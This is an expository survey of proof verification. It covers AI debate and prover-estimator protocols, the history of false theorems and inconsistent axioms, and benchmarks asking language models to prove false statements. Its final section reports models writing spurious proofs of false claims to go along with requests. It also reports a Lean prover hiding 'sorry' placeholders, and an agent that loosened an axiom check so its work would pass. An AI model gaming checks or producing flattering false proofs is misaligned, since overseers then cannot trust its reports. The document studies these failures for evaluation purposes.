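A false total in the sumcheck example makes the prover's polynomial wrong for at least 99 of the 101 numbers that the verifier might pick. Errors in ordinary arguments do not spread like this. One false step in 1,000 can invalidate the conclusion, and a reader who checks ten steps at random has only a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

This is a problem for the debate method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In one version, a debater splits its claim into smaller ones, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they disagree about something the judge can check. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the opponent can always find a false part of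 a false claim, and a limited judge can again settle any question in PSPACE.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems between human debaters. The dishonest debater could often give an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could only insist that there was an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long but correct argument. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so it is unclear how many of the flaws such experts would have found.

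Prime numbers provide a clearer case. A fast test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none from X upwards. One of the two parts must be false, but the opponent can't tell which without information about the factors that no known method can find in a reasonable time. If the opponent guesses, the debater can split that part in two and repeat the trick. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because the argument looks suspicious, but they found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

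So debate guarantees much less when the debaters are limited than when they are unlimited. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to withstand a few errors.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the prover's opponent does not have to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this for the chosen part, and at the end a human judges one small question. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimates were and on whether it named the direction of the error correctly.

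Suppose the prover divides a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one part is false and give each a 25 per cent chance of being false, which fits its belief that the whole claim is false. The prover will probably pick a true part, for which the estimate is wrong by only 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about 6 points. The prover earns very little because it cannot find a large mistake in the estimates.

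Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computing power, that prevents the prover from profiting much on average from false answers. An honest prover can be sure of a good reward only if it can answer every smaller question into which the argument divides and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The protocol works better when ρ is smaller.

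For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly disappear, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A mathematical proof is much less stable. If it needs all q of its steps, one error in a random place gives each step a 1/q chance of being wrong but always destroys the proof, so ρ is q. For such proofs, the protocol offers little advantage over checking steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters might instead have to prove mathematical claims in Lean.

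The guarantee has other limits. It concerns average performance over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers and that nobody could run in practice, so developers would have to find one by training. The computation the estimator needs also grows about eightfold with each additional part, so the prover can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

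The paper's main theorem was wrong at first. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one part given the truth of others. The correct version uses the probability of each part on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are listed as authors on the July 2026 version.

### Conditions that real checking may not meet

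The sumcheck verifier has an exact claim to check, and it can evaluate the polynomial on its own in the last step. Someone must turn a mathematician's claim in English into an exact statement before any of these protocols applies. Even numerical claims may be inexact, because computers usually round numbers as they calculate. An honest prover's total may therefore differ slightly from the true one, and the ordinary sumcheck protocol would reject it. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues developed a version that tolerates small differences, and it detects large errors more reliably than small ones.

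A verifier must also limit the number of attempts or account for them in its error bound. In the sumcheck example, a cheater has at most a 0.35 per cent chance of passing both runs, but if it can make 100 attempts and needs only one to succeed, its chance rises to as much as 30 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to any checker with a small chance of error if an AI system can submit thousands of candidate proofs.

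The theorems assume that the verifier follows its instructions perfectly, and debate assumes that the human judge always answers the last small question correctly. Real verifiers contain programming errors, and people make systematic mistakes that a capable debater could learn to exploit.

Finally, a perfect protocol establishes only the claim the verifier asks about. A prover could use such a protocol to show that a proof assistant accepts a certain file, without the verifier having to run the proof assistant. If the proof assistant has a soundness bug, that claim may be true even when the file ends in 1 = 2.

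## False theorems and inconsistent axioms in the history of mathematics

Mathematicians have mostly checked proofs by reading them, without the exact rules of an interactive verifier. They have sometimes accepted a proof of an impossible claim because nobody noticed a bad step. A few times, someone has proposed axioms from which a contradiction follows by correct steps.

### False theorems that mathematicians accepted

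In 1821, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published the *Cours d'Analyse*, a textbook meant to make calculus rigorous. One of its theorems says that if infinitely many continuous functions have a convergent sum, the sum is continuous too, meaning that its graph has no jumps. *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts that Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that the theorem "suffers exceptions". Abel's example was

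sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is a smooth wave. The sum equals x/2 between −π and π, so it approaches π/2 as x nears π, but it is 0 at π itself.

A simpler series makes the error easier to find. For x between 0 and 1, take the terms x, x² − x, x³ − x² and so on. The first n terms add up to xⁿ, so the whole sum is 0 when x is less than 1 and jumps to 1 when x is 1. Cauchy's proof splits the series into its first n terms, whose sum is continuous, and a remainder that is tiny if n is large. But the n needed depends on x. Bringing the remainder below 0.01 takes 44 terms at x = 0.9 and 459 at x = 0.99, and no single number of terms is enough for every x below 1. The modern theorem therefore requires uniform convergence, which means that one n works for all values of x.

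Philipp Seidel and George Stokes published more exceptions in the 1840s, according to *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011). Cauchy did not return to the theorem until 1853, when he required the series to converge "always". Historians still argue about what he meant. Abraham Robinson, who gave infinitely small numbers a rigorous definition in the 1960s, thought the 1821 version required convergence only at ordinary numbers and was false. As *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) explains, Robinson read the 1853 version as also requiring convergence at points infinitely close to them, which makes it true.

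In 1750, Leonhard Euler stated his formula for polyhedra, which says that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, point out that Euler took the absence of holes and cavities for granted, and that a rigorous definition took another hundred years of debate. Whether the formula is incorrect, as they call it, depends on what "polyhedron" means. It is a theorem about convex solids, which have no dents, holes or cavities, but an impossible claim about all solids with flat faces.

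False theorems affected a whole field in the case of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which led the study of surfaces defined by polynomial equations around 1900. Its leading members relied heavily on geometric intuition, and outsiders found it hard to tell which results they had proved. In 1946, Francesco Severi claimed that a surface defined by an equation of degree six has at most 52 nodes, which are isolated points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth constructed one with 65 in 1996. In the 1930s, Severi had also claimed that a finite number of parameters could classify groups of points on any surface, under a certain notion of equivalence. David Mumford refuted this for a large class of surfaces in 1968. By then, Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others had rebuilt the subject on stricter algebraic foundations, and many of the school's theorems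 had survived.

### A counterexample that did not reveal the mistake

Around 1990, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky claimed to have proved a version of an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's, that strict ∞-groupoids can represent every homotopy type. A homotopy type is what remains of a shape when stretching and bending don't count. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure made of points, paths between them, deformations of paths, deformations of those deformations, and so on. It is strict if certain algebraic laws hold exactly.

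In 1998, Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that they cannot represent even the surface of an ordinary ball. Consider deformations that start and end at the path that stays at one point. There are two ways to combine them, written here as a · b and a ∘ b. Let e be the deformation that does nothing. In a strict structure, the two operations satisfy

(a ∘ b) · (c ∘ d) = (a · c) ∘ (b · d).

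Inserting e in two different places gives

a · b = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = a ∘ b

a · b = (e ∘ a) · (b ∘ e) = (e · b) ∘ (a · e) = b ∘ a.

In a strict structure, a ∘ b and b ∘ a are exactly equal. On a sphere, they are not equal, but one can be deformed into the other, and how this happens is part of the sphere's homotopy type. A strict structure loses that information. Simpson said that experts already knew this. He contributed an argument that covers every reasonable way of turning the algebra into shapes, including the one Kapranov and Voevodsky used.

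Simpson could not find the faulty step in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof, so it was not obvious whether his paper or theirs was wrong. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalled that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. He remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013. He blamed the delay partly on the fact that nobody had located the error and partly on reputation. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but nobody challenged him and Kapranov, who were well known by then, Voevodsky having won the Fields Medal in 2002.

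Mathematicians did not find the invalid step until 2020, 22 years after Simpson's refutation, when Hadzihasanovic's *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* traced the error to one sentence in the proof of a lemma. The sentence asserts that a sequence of elementary moves always connects two diagrams of a certain kind. Hadzihasanovic gave a counterexample to this claim and proved a version of the first half of the original argument.

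### Kempe's flawed proof of a true theorem

The four colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed that country, coloured the rest of the map, and put the country back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries. With five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap works by itself, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on. In 1890, Percy Heawood presented a map on which this happens.

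Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's method but not his claim. Heawood used the sound part of the method to prove that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof that Rocq could check.

Kempe's proof was invalid, although the theorem is true. This kind of error is harder to detect than Cauchy's or Voevodsky's because the theorem has no counterexample to expose it, so someone has to check the proof itself.

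### Russell's paradox

In 1893, Gottlob Frege published the first volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, in which he set out to derive arithmetic from logic. For any condition he could state, his system let him form the class of all things that meet it. Under his Basic Law V, the class of Fs is the same as the class of Gs exactly when every F is a G and every G is an F. Frege wrote in the foreword that this was the only law he expected anyone to dispute.

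Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* was at the printer, with a contradiction. Some classes are not members of themselves. The class of teacups, for example, is not a teacup. Let R be the class of all classes that are not members of themselves.

1. A class x is in R if and only if x is not in x.
2. Since R is itself a class, line 1 applies to it, so R is in R if and only if R is not in R.
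3. Suppose R is in R. Then by line 2 it is not, which contradicts the supposition. So R is not in R.
4. By line 2 again, R is in R.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other.

Line 1 depends on Law V in Frege's system, although it looks like a mere definition. Frege took "x is in the class c" to mean that x meets some condition and c is the class of things that meet it. So if x is in R, then x meets some condition G, and R is the class of things that meet G. But G may differ from the condition that defines R, which is not being a member of itself. Only Law V guarantees that x meets that condition too.

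Every step is valid. The argument does not use the law that each statement is either true or false, so it also works in intuitionistic logic. Because a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion), Frege's system also contains a formal proof of 2 + 2 = 5. People have actually proved impossible claims only in this way, which requires false axioms but no exceptional ability.

Frege accepted the contradiction at once and blamed Law V in an appendix to the second volume. He proposed a weaker law, which later logicians also found to be inconsistent with obvious facts. Ernst Zermelo's axioms of 1908 were a more durable repair. They let a condition define a set only by picking out members of a set that already exists. Given a set A, let R be the set of members of A that are not members of themselves. If R were in A, Russell's argument would give a contradiction, so R is not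 in A. The same reasoning therefore gives a harmless theorem, that no set contains everything.

### Three later systems

Alonzo Church proposed a system of logic based on functions in 1932. He hoped to avoid Russell's paradox by restricting the law that each statement is either true or false. His students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction from the system in 1935. Because Church let functions apply to themselves, the system allowed sentences like the one in Curry's paradox. Church dropped the logical postulates and kept the part about functions, now called the lambda calculus, which became a foundation of computer science.

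In 1971, Per Martin-Löf circulated a type theory with a type of all types, which belonged to itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed within about a year that this leads to a contradiction. The type of all types makes it possible to form a type of all well-founded orderings, meaning those without endless descending chains. Arranging these orderings by length produces another well-founded ordering, which is longer than every ordering in the collection. But it also belongs to the collection, so it would have to be longer than itself. Martin-Löf replaced the single type with a series of universes, each belonging to the next, and Lean and Rocq use a similar hierarchy.

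In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt proposed an axiom about extremely large infinite sets, under which the universe of all sets can be mapped into itself in a way that moves at least one set but preserves every statement about sets. Around 1970, Kenneth Kunen used the axiom of choice, one of the standard axioms of set theory, to prove that Reinhardt's axiom is inconsistent with them. His proof shows that the axioms cannot all be true together, but not which of them is false. Set theorists kept choice as standard and gave up Reinhardt's axiom, though some still study it in systems without choice, where nobody knows whether it is inconsistent.

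In all these cases, mathematicians accepted the derivation as valid and changed the axioms. Church's case is the least clear, because his postulates were a proposed logic. But Kleene and Rosser used ordinary mathematical reasoning to show that it was inconsistent, and nobody questioned that reasoning. Some paraconsistent logicians have argued for keeping Frege's unrestricted classes and weakening the rules of inference instead. Most mathematicians have seen no reason to do this, since Zermelo's axioms let them prove nearly everything they wanted to.

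### Edward Nelson's claim about arithmetic

Baez (27 September 2011) reported in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* that Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, said he was writing up a proof that both Peano arithmetic and a small part of a much weaker system are inconsistent. If he was right, the ordinary rules for whole numbers would prove that 1 = 2. Baez respected Nelson's earlier work but expected to find a mistake.

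Nelson's plan used the complexity of a number, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had shown that for each consistent theory with enough arithmetic, there is a length ℓ such that the theory cannot prove that any particular number has complexity greater than ℓ. If it could, a program shorter than ℓ could search the theory's proofs until it found such a number, then print it. The number would then have complexity below ℓ, and the theory could prove this too.

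Chaitin's theorem assumes that the theory is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, Nelson's theory could not prove its own consistency. Nelson therefore wanted to use only proofs below certain complexity limits, among which his theory could rule out contradictions. The mathematician Terence Tao objected that this approach fails no matter which proofs the program searches.

- If the program searches all proofs, it can be short. But the proof it finds may exceed the limits, and to get a contradiction Nelson would then need to assume that the whole theory is consistent.
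- If the program searches only proofs within the limits, it has to contain those limits. Nelson's argument goes through more than 2^ℓ different limits, and there are too few short programs to specify them all. For some limits the program is therefore longer than ℓ, and Chaitin's argument no longer works.

Nelson disagreed at first. On 1 October, after Tao had explained the problem again, he replied, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong." He withdrew the claim in a message to a mailing list for logicians (Nelson, 2011, *inconsistency of P*) and credited Daniel Tausk with finding the error independently. He added that the consistency of arithmetic was still an open problem.

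The logician Harvey Friedman asked in reply how an incorrect proof had got past Nelson's proof checker. *Here we go again* (2011) quotes Nelson's report that his program had checked 733 axioms, definitions and theorems in 93 seconds. But Nelson had never given the checker a contradiction. The argument that Tao criticised was an outline, which Nelson described as "only a plan for future work" in a message quoted in *inconsistency of P* (Raatikainen, 2011). Raatikainen doubted that Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw.

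Nelson went back to work the next day. After his death, Sam Buss and Tao wrote an afterword to his unfinished *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015). They thought his revised plan again seemed to need the assumption that the theory was consistent, though they allowed that he might have had a different argument in mind. Nelson had intended to finish by writing out an explicit contradiction for a computer to check. This would have been the right kind of evidence, because other mathematicians could have checked each line without sharing his views about numbers.

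### Reasons to trust today's axioms

The simplest reason to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent is that its axioms seem true of the whole numbers, and true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. Nelson thought that this reasoning was circular. Applying the rules for addition enough times turns an expression such as 2 + 3 into a row of strokes. For towers of powers, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, the number of steps may be so large that only another such tower can express it. He argued that anyone who believes the process always ends must already believe in the numbers whose existence is in question.

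This is a fair objection to the claim that arithmetic rests on no assumptions, but it does not show that the axioms contradict each other. Nelson knew this and looked for a contradiction separately. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone might one day find an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic.

Other evidence comes from connections between systems. As Baez explains, the system in which Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic, because it adds his longer induction to a weaker form of arithmetic. Gödel showed in 1933 that if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so is its intuitionistic counterpart, which many mathematicians had considered safer. A contradiction in Peano arithmetic would therefore also show that systems people accept for quite different reasons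 are inconsistent. These connections make a mistake peculiar to one system less likely, though they would not persuade someone who doubts all of them.

The standard axioms also have a good record. Mathematicians have worked with Peano arithmetic since 1889 and with ZFC in essentially its present form since the 1920s, and logicians have deliberately explored their strangest consequences without finding a contradiction. The systems that failed did so much sooner. Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system nine years after its first volume appeared, and the systems of Church, Martin-Löf and Reinhardt each failed within about four years. Self-reference partly explains these failures. Frege, Church and Martin-Löf all allowed some unrestricted form of it, such as a class of all classes, whereas ZFC builds sets in stages from sets that already exist. Reinhardt's axiom had no such obvious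 warning sign, so avoiding self-reference does not guarantee consistency.

The evidence for consistency is stronger for some axioms than for others. In ordinary work, mathematicians use arithmetic constantly but need only a small part of ZFC's power, so they test the rest of ZFC much less. Fewer people have used the newest axioms about large infinite sets, and for less time. A contradiction in ZFC would also affect few theorems outside set theory, because most of them can be proved from much weaker axioms. When an ordinary proof leads to a surprising result, a mistake in the proof is therefore a far more likely explanation than an inconsistency in arithmetic.

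### Errors that nobody has found

These errors were found because someone had a reason to check the work. Abel and Simpson found counterexamples, and Heawood tested Kempe's method. Voevodsky discovered a false lemma in another of his own papers when he lectured at the Institute for Advanced Study in 1999–2000 and Pierre Deligne checked every step. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their work without noticing the error. Voevodsky was able to replace the lemma with a weaker one. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

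A list of detected errors therefore gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many published proofs contain mistakes that no reader has noticed. One could estimate the number of unnoticed errors in a collection of papers by having two people check it independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors. If that reader also found about half of all the errors, the total is about 30. Together the readers found 25, so they missed about 5. But this assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If some are so subtle that both readers would almost certainly miss them, the true number could be much higher.

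The recorded delays are also biased, because they cover only errors that somebody eventually found. Kempe's proof stood for eleven years, and Severi's claim about points on surfaces stood for more than thirty. DeMillo and Lipton argue that the volume of machine-written proofs guarantees that most of their flaws will go undetected. This may be right, but historical cases can neither confirm nor refute it, since their flaws were all detected.

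The same limitation applies to axioms. No one has found a contradiction in ZFC in a century, which we would expect if ZFC is consistent, but also if the shortest proof of a contradiction were too long for anyone to have found.

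## Experiments in which AI models are asked to prove false statements

Any supposed proof of an impossible claim must contain an error or rest on a false axiom, so a reader can reject it without finding the flaw. Researchers use this fact to test AI language models. They ask a model to prove statements that have already been disproved and count how often it writes a "proof".

### BrokenMath

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, started with more than 600 problems from high-school competitions held in 2025, which were unlikely to be in most models' training data. They gave each problem and its solution to a small model, GPT-5-mini, which rewrote the ending so that the task was to prove something false. One example in its instructions uses the equation 7ˣ + 13ʸ = 2ᶻ. The only solution in positive whole numbers is x = 3, y = 2, z = 9, since 343 + 169 = 512. In the rewritten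 problem, the task is to prove that there are at least two solutions.

That example also shows how easily a rewritten statement can turn out to be true. It refers to "natural numbers", and if these include zero, 7⁰ + 13⁰ = 2¹ is a second solution. Petrov and colleagues therefore had a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist review every problem. The reviewer reworded statements to make them more plausible and discarded any that were meaningless or too obviously false. This left 504 problems, of which 321 had originally asked for a proof and 183 for a final answer, such as a number.

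Ten models attempted the problems, and GPT-5-mini classified each answer by a majority vote of three runs. Its classifications matched human labels on 95 per cent of a sample of 250 answers. Classifying answers was easier than grading proofs, because GPT-5-mini had the original problem and only needed to recognise whether an answer accepted the false statement.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, but still "proved" 29.0 per cent of the false statements. The rates were 33.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, 37.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40.0 for Grok 4 Fast, 43.4 for Grok 4 and 46.6 for o4-mini. Three models based on Qwen3 ranged from 55.6 to 65.1 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, 70.2 per cent. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to "prove" fewer false statements (correlation −0.62), although DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, since it came third at solving the originals.

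For some models, the simplest remedy, telling the model to check the statement before trying to prove it, was also the most effective. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 percentage points. The instruction added no mathematical knowledge, which means that much of the model's original rate cannot have been due to a lack of ability. Repeatedly checking and revising its own answer lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's rate from 55.6 to 43.1 per cent. Further training on about 13,000 examples, most of them good responses to false statements, lowered it only to 51.0 per cent. Choosing among 16 answers by the model's stated confidence made little difference. No remedy brought any model's rate close to zero.

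### Results for models from 2026

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a regularly updated collection of mathematical tests from ETH Zurich and the research institute INSAIT. One test, BrokenArXiv, contains 87 false statements based on the abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. Its makers might, for example, reverse an implication or restate a conjecture that the paper disproves. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says that it cannot prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof.

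The table gives scores as percentages, and higher is better in every column. The research questions and final-answer contests require only a result, while the olympiad requires full proofs.

| Model | False research claims (BrokenArXiv) | Research questions | Final-answer contests | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7 | 67.0 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
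| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2 | 66.4 | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.2 | 59.8 | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7 | 56.2 | 72.5 | 51.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2 | 45.0 | 66.1 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 58.0 | 78.3 | 47.0 |

Mathematical ability does not explain these differences well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same share of research questions, but GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high on the false claims. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more research questions than Kimi K2.6 or Step 3.5 Flash but had the lowest score on the false claims.

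BrokenArXiv uses harder statements and a different scoring method than BrokenMath, so its results do not show that models have become worse. The results also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than its predecessor, and developers have since released stronger models. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date.

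### Mistakes, agreement and blanket scepticism

A model may write an invalid proof because it gets the mathematics wrong, as Kempe did with the four colour theorem. It may also accept a false premise that it could have refuted, which researchers call sycophancy when the premise comes from the user. Or it may produce whatever kind of answer scores well, whether or not the mathematics is right.

Petrov and colleagues also gave the models the original problems, which partly separated mistakes from a tendency to agree with the false statement. GPT-5 "proved" 47.7 per cent of the false versions of proof problems it had failed to solve in their original form, and 21.5 per cent of the false versions of those it had solved. Lack of ability is a less likely explanation for the second figure, because the model had been able to prove the result that the false version contradicts. The comparison is not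 exact, because another AI model judged whether the proofs of the original problems were correct.

In another experiment, researchers asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false statement from BrokenMath, and asked it to prove "its" theorem. Rates of spurious proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. Models therefore accept false premises that appear to be their own, so "sycophancy" may be too narrow a word for the problem.

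Human graders' comments in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, show why counting how often models spot false statements can mislead. One problem asked for a proof of a theorem about minimum spanning trees, the networks that connect a set of points with the least total edge weight, but one direction of the theorem was false. GPT-5 Pro noticed this and then offered a proof of a different false claim. A test that only checked whether the model noticed the error would have counted this as a success, but the grader gave it 0.25. Given a false statement in algebra, o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute it but still concluded that it was true.

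A test made up entirely of false statements also lets a model get a perfect score without knowing any mathematics, by answering "false" every time. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, addressed this with 3,026 pairs, each containing a claim from a research paper and a corrupted version of it. They trained a small model on these pairs and rewarded it only for the correct verdict, "true" or "false".

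After training, the model's score on the "disprove" version of BrokenArXiv, which contains only false statements, rose from 40.4 to 86.9 per cent. To check this result, Cheng and colleagues also tested the model on 200 true and 200 false statements that it had not seen in training. It called 79 per cent of the false statements false, but also 51.5 per cent of the true ones. Before training, both figures had been about 38 per cent. The model had become somewhat better at telling true statements from false ones, but much of the apparent improvement came from calling statements false more often, whether or not they were. If one statement in ten were false, about 85 per cent of the statements it called false would be true.

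When the trained model was asked to prove the false statements, its score rose only from 14.6 to 19.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. Learning to give better verdicts therefore did not clearly stop it from writing proofs of them on request.

These experiments suggest a better design, in which researchers could show a model matched true and false statements and ask first for a verdict and then, in a separate conversation, for a proof. A model that calls a false statement false but offers a proof when asked is going along with the request. One that calls the false statement true and then "proves" it is probably mistaken, and one that rejects true and false statements equally often is not distinguishing between them. To detect answers that merely satisfy a scoring rule, researchers need a second check that played no part in the model's training or in selecting its answers.

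### Full proofs and AI graders

A model can reach the right final answer by invalid reasoning, so tests that check only final answers can miss invalid proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs, scored just under 5 per cent on it. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 olympiad and 97 per cent on two leading final-answer contests, so the best model now does about as well on proofs as on final answers at this level. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 31 points lower on the olympiad than on final-answer contests, though the contests differ in difficulty and the olympiad has only six problems.

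The official jury of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, also graded AI solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in a system designed for writing proofs, scored 86 per cent, which would have put it among the top three human participants. The jury knew that an AI system had written the solutions.

For the 2026 olympiad, three AI models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The AI graders' combined marks were within one percentage point of the final human marks for each of the three models compared, but the individual graders differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs received 47.0 per cent of the marks from the human reviewers, 47.0 from GPT-5.4, 58.9 from Claude itself and 66.1 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewers withheld 53 per cent of the marks and Gemini only 34 per cent, so Gemini missed at least a third of what the reviewers penalised. Gemini also gave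 its own proofs 85.7 per cent, compared with 74.4 from the reviewers.

The close agreement of the combined marks may make the AI graders look more accurate than they are. The human reviewers were revising existing marks, not grading from scratch, so they may have overlooked some of the same errors. The totals also do not show how many flawed proofs each grader accepted.

AI graders did worse at choosing between answers to false problems. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen3 models write four answers to each problem and then pick the best. This lowered the rate of spurious proofs by only 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points, because the models often chose a spurious proof even when another of the four answers didn't contain one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide for economists who use AI, reports that some AI judges in QEDBench gave near-perfect scores to demonstrably false derivations.

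Adding AI graders helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Proofs that compile but assume the result

Proof assistants avoid this problem because a kernel checks each proof by fixed rules. But AI systems that search for proofs often use a quicker test, which is whether the proof assistant Lean compiles the file without an error. Lean can do this even when part of the proof is missing.

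Someone writing a proof in Lean can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom. A file that claims to prove 2 + 2 = 5 will then compile, even if the kernel has no bugs, because the proof assumes its conclusion. Compiling is therefore not enough to show that a claim has been proved. Test programs usually also search each file for the word "sorry", but this check can fail.

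Gusev and Bernal Neira mention an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for relying on this placeholder. The figures come from *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), in which Vamshi and Yang tested three AI provers on four sets of problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B wrote all 44 proofs, working on a set of 659 problems from the Putnam competition. A search program divided each problem into smaller goals and allowed the prover 128 attempts.

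The 44 proofs had compiled, and a search had found none containing the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. But DeepSeek's developers had already documented a fault in Lean's interface that could hide the usual sign of a gap. Vamshi and Yang therefore had Lean list the axioms behind every compiled proof, and found the placeholder's axiom in 19.

The audit changed which system appeared to be better. Before it, DeepSeek's prover had apparently solved 44 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B had solved 36. Afterwards, DeepSeek's total was 25 and Goedel's was still 36. When DeepSeek's prover wrote whole proofs without the search program, the audit rejected 8 of 18, almost the same proportion as the 19 of 44 it rejected with the program. So the search program may have produced more rejected files because it produced more files that compiled.

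Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs among the successes of the other two provers, or among DeepSeek's successes on the other three sets of problems. The result therefore shows that compilation is an unreliable test of a proof, but not that 43 per cent of AI-written formal proofs are spurious. Vamshi and Yang call the behaviour reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule without doing the intended task. The term fits the files, but the counts don't show why the prover writes them, though training that rewards any file Lean accepts would also reward these.

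*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a clearer case of a system changing the test, from a project in which AI agents translated a theorem from quantum complexity theory into Lean. An automatic check failed if a theorem depended on an unexpected axiom. While trying to repair a failed check, an agent added the placeholder for a missing proof to the list of permitted axioms. A separate audit detected the change 14 minutes later, and a later edit restored the list and supplied the proof. The project recorded no other case of an agent loosening this check.

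Listing the axioms a proof uses does not reveal every unproved assumption. If a theorem needs a premise that nobody has proved, its author can write the premise into the statement, as in "if P, then Q". The proof may then use only standard axioms, but it does not establish Q. The project above did this openly with one unproved premise and relied on other checks and human review to catch hidden ones. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes another project, in which a finished theorem must have no placeholders, compile without warnings and depend on exactly Lean's three standard axioms. Even then, the project does not treat successful compilation as evidence that the theorem has the intended meaning.

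### Limits of altered competition problems

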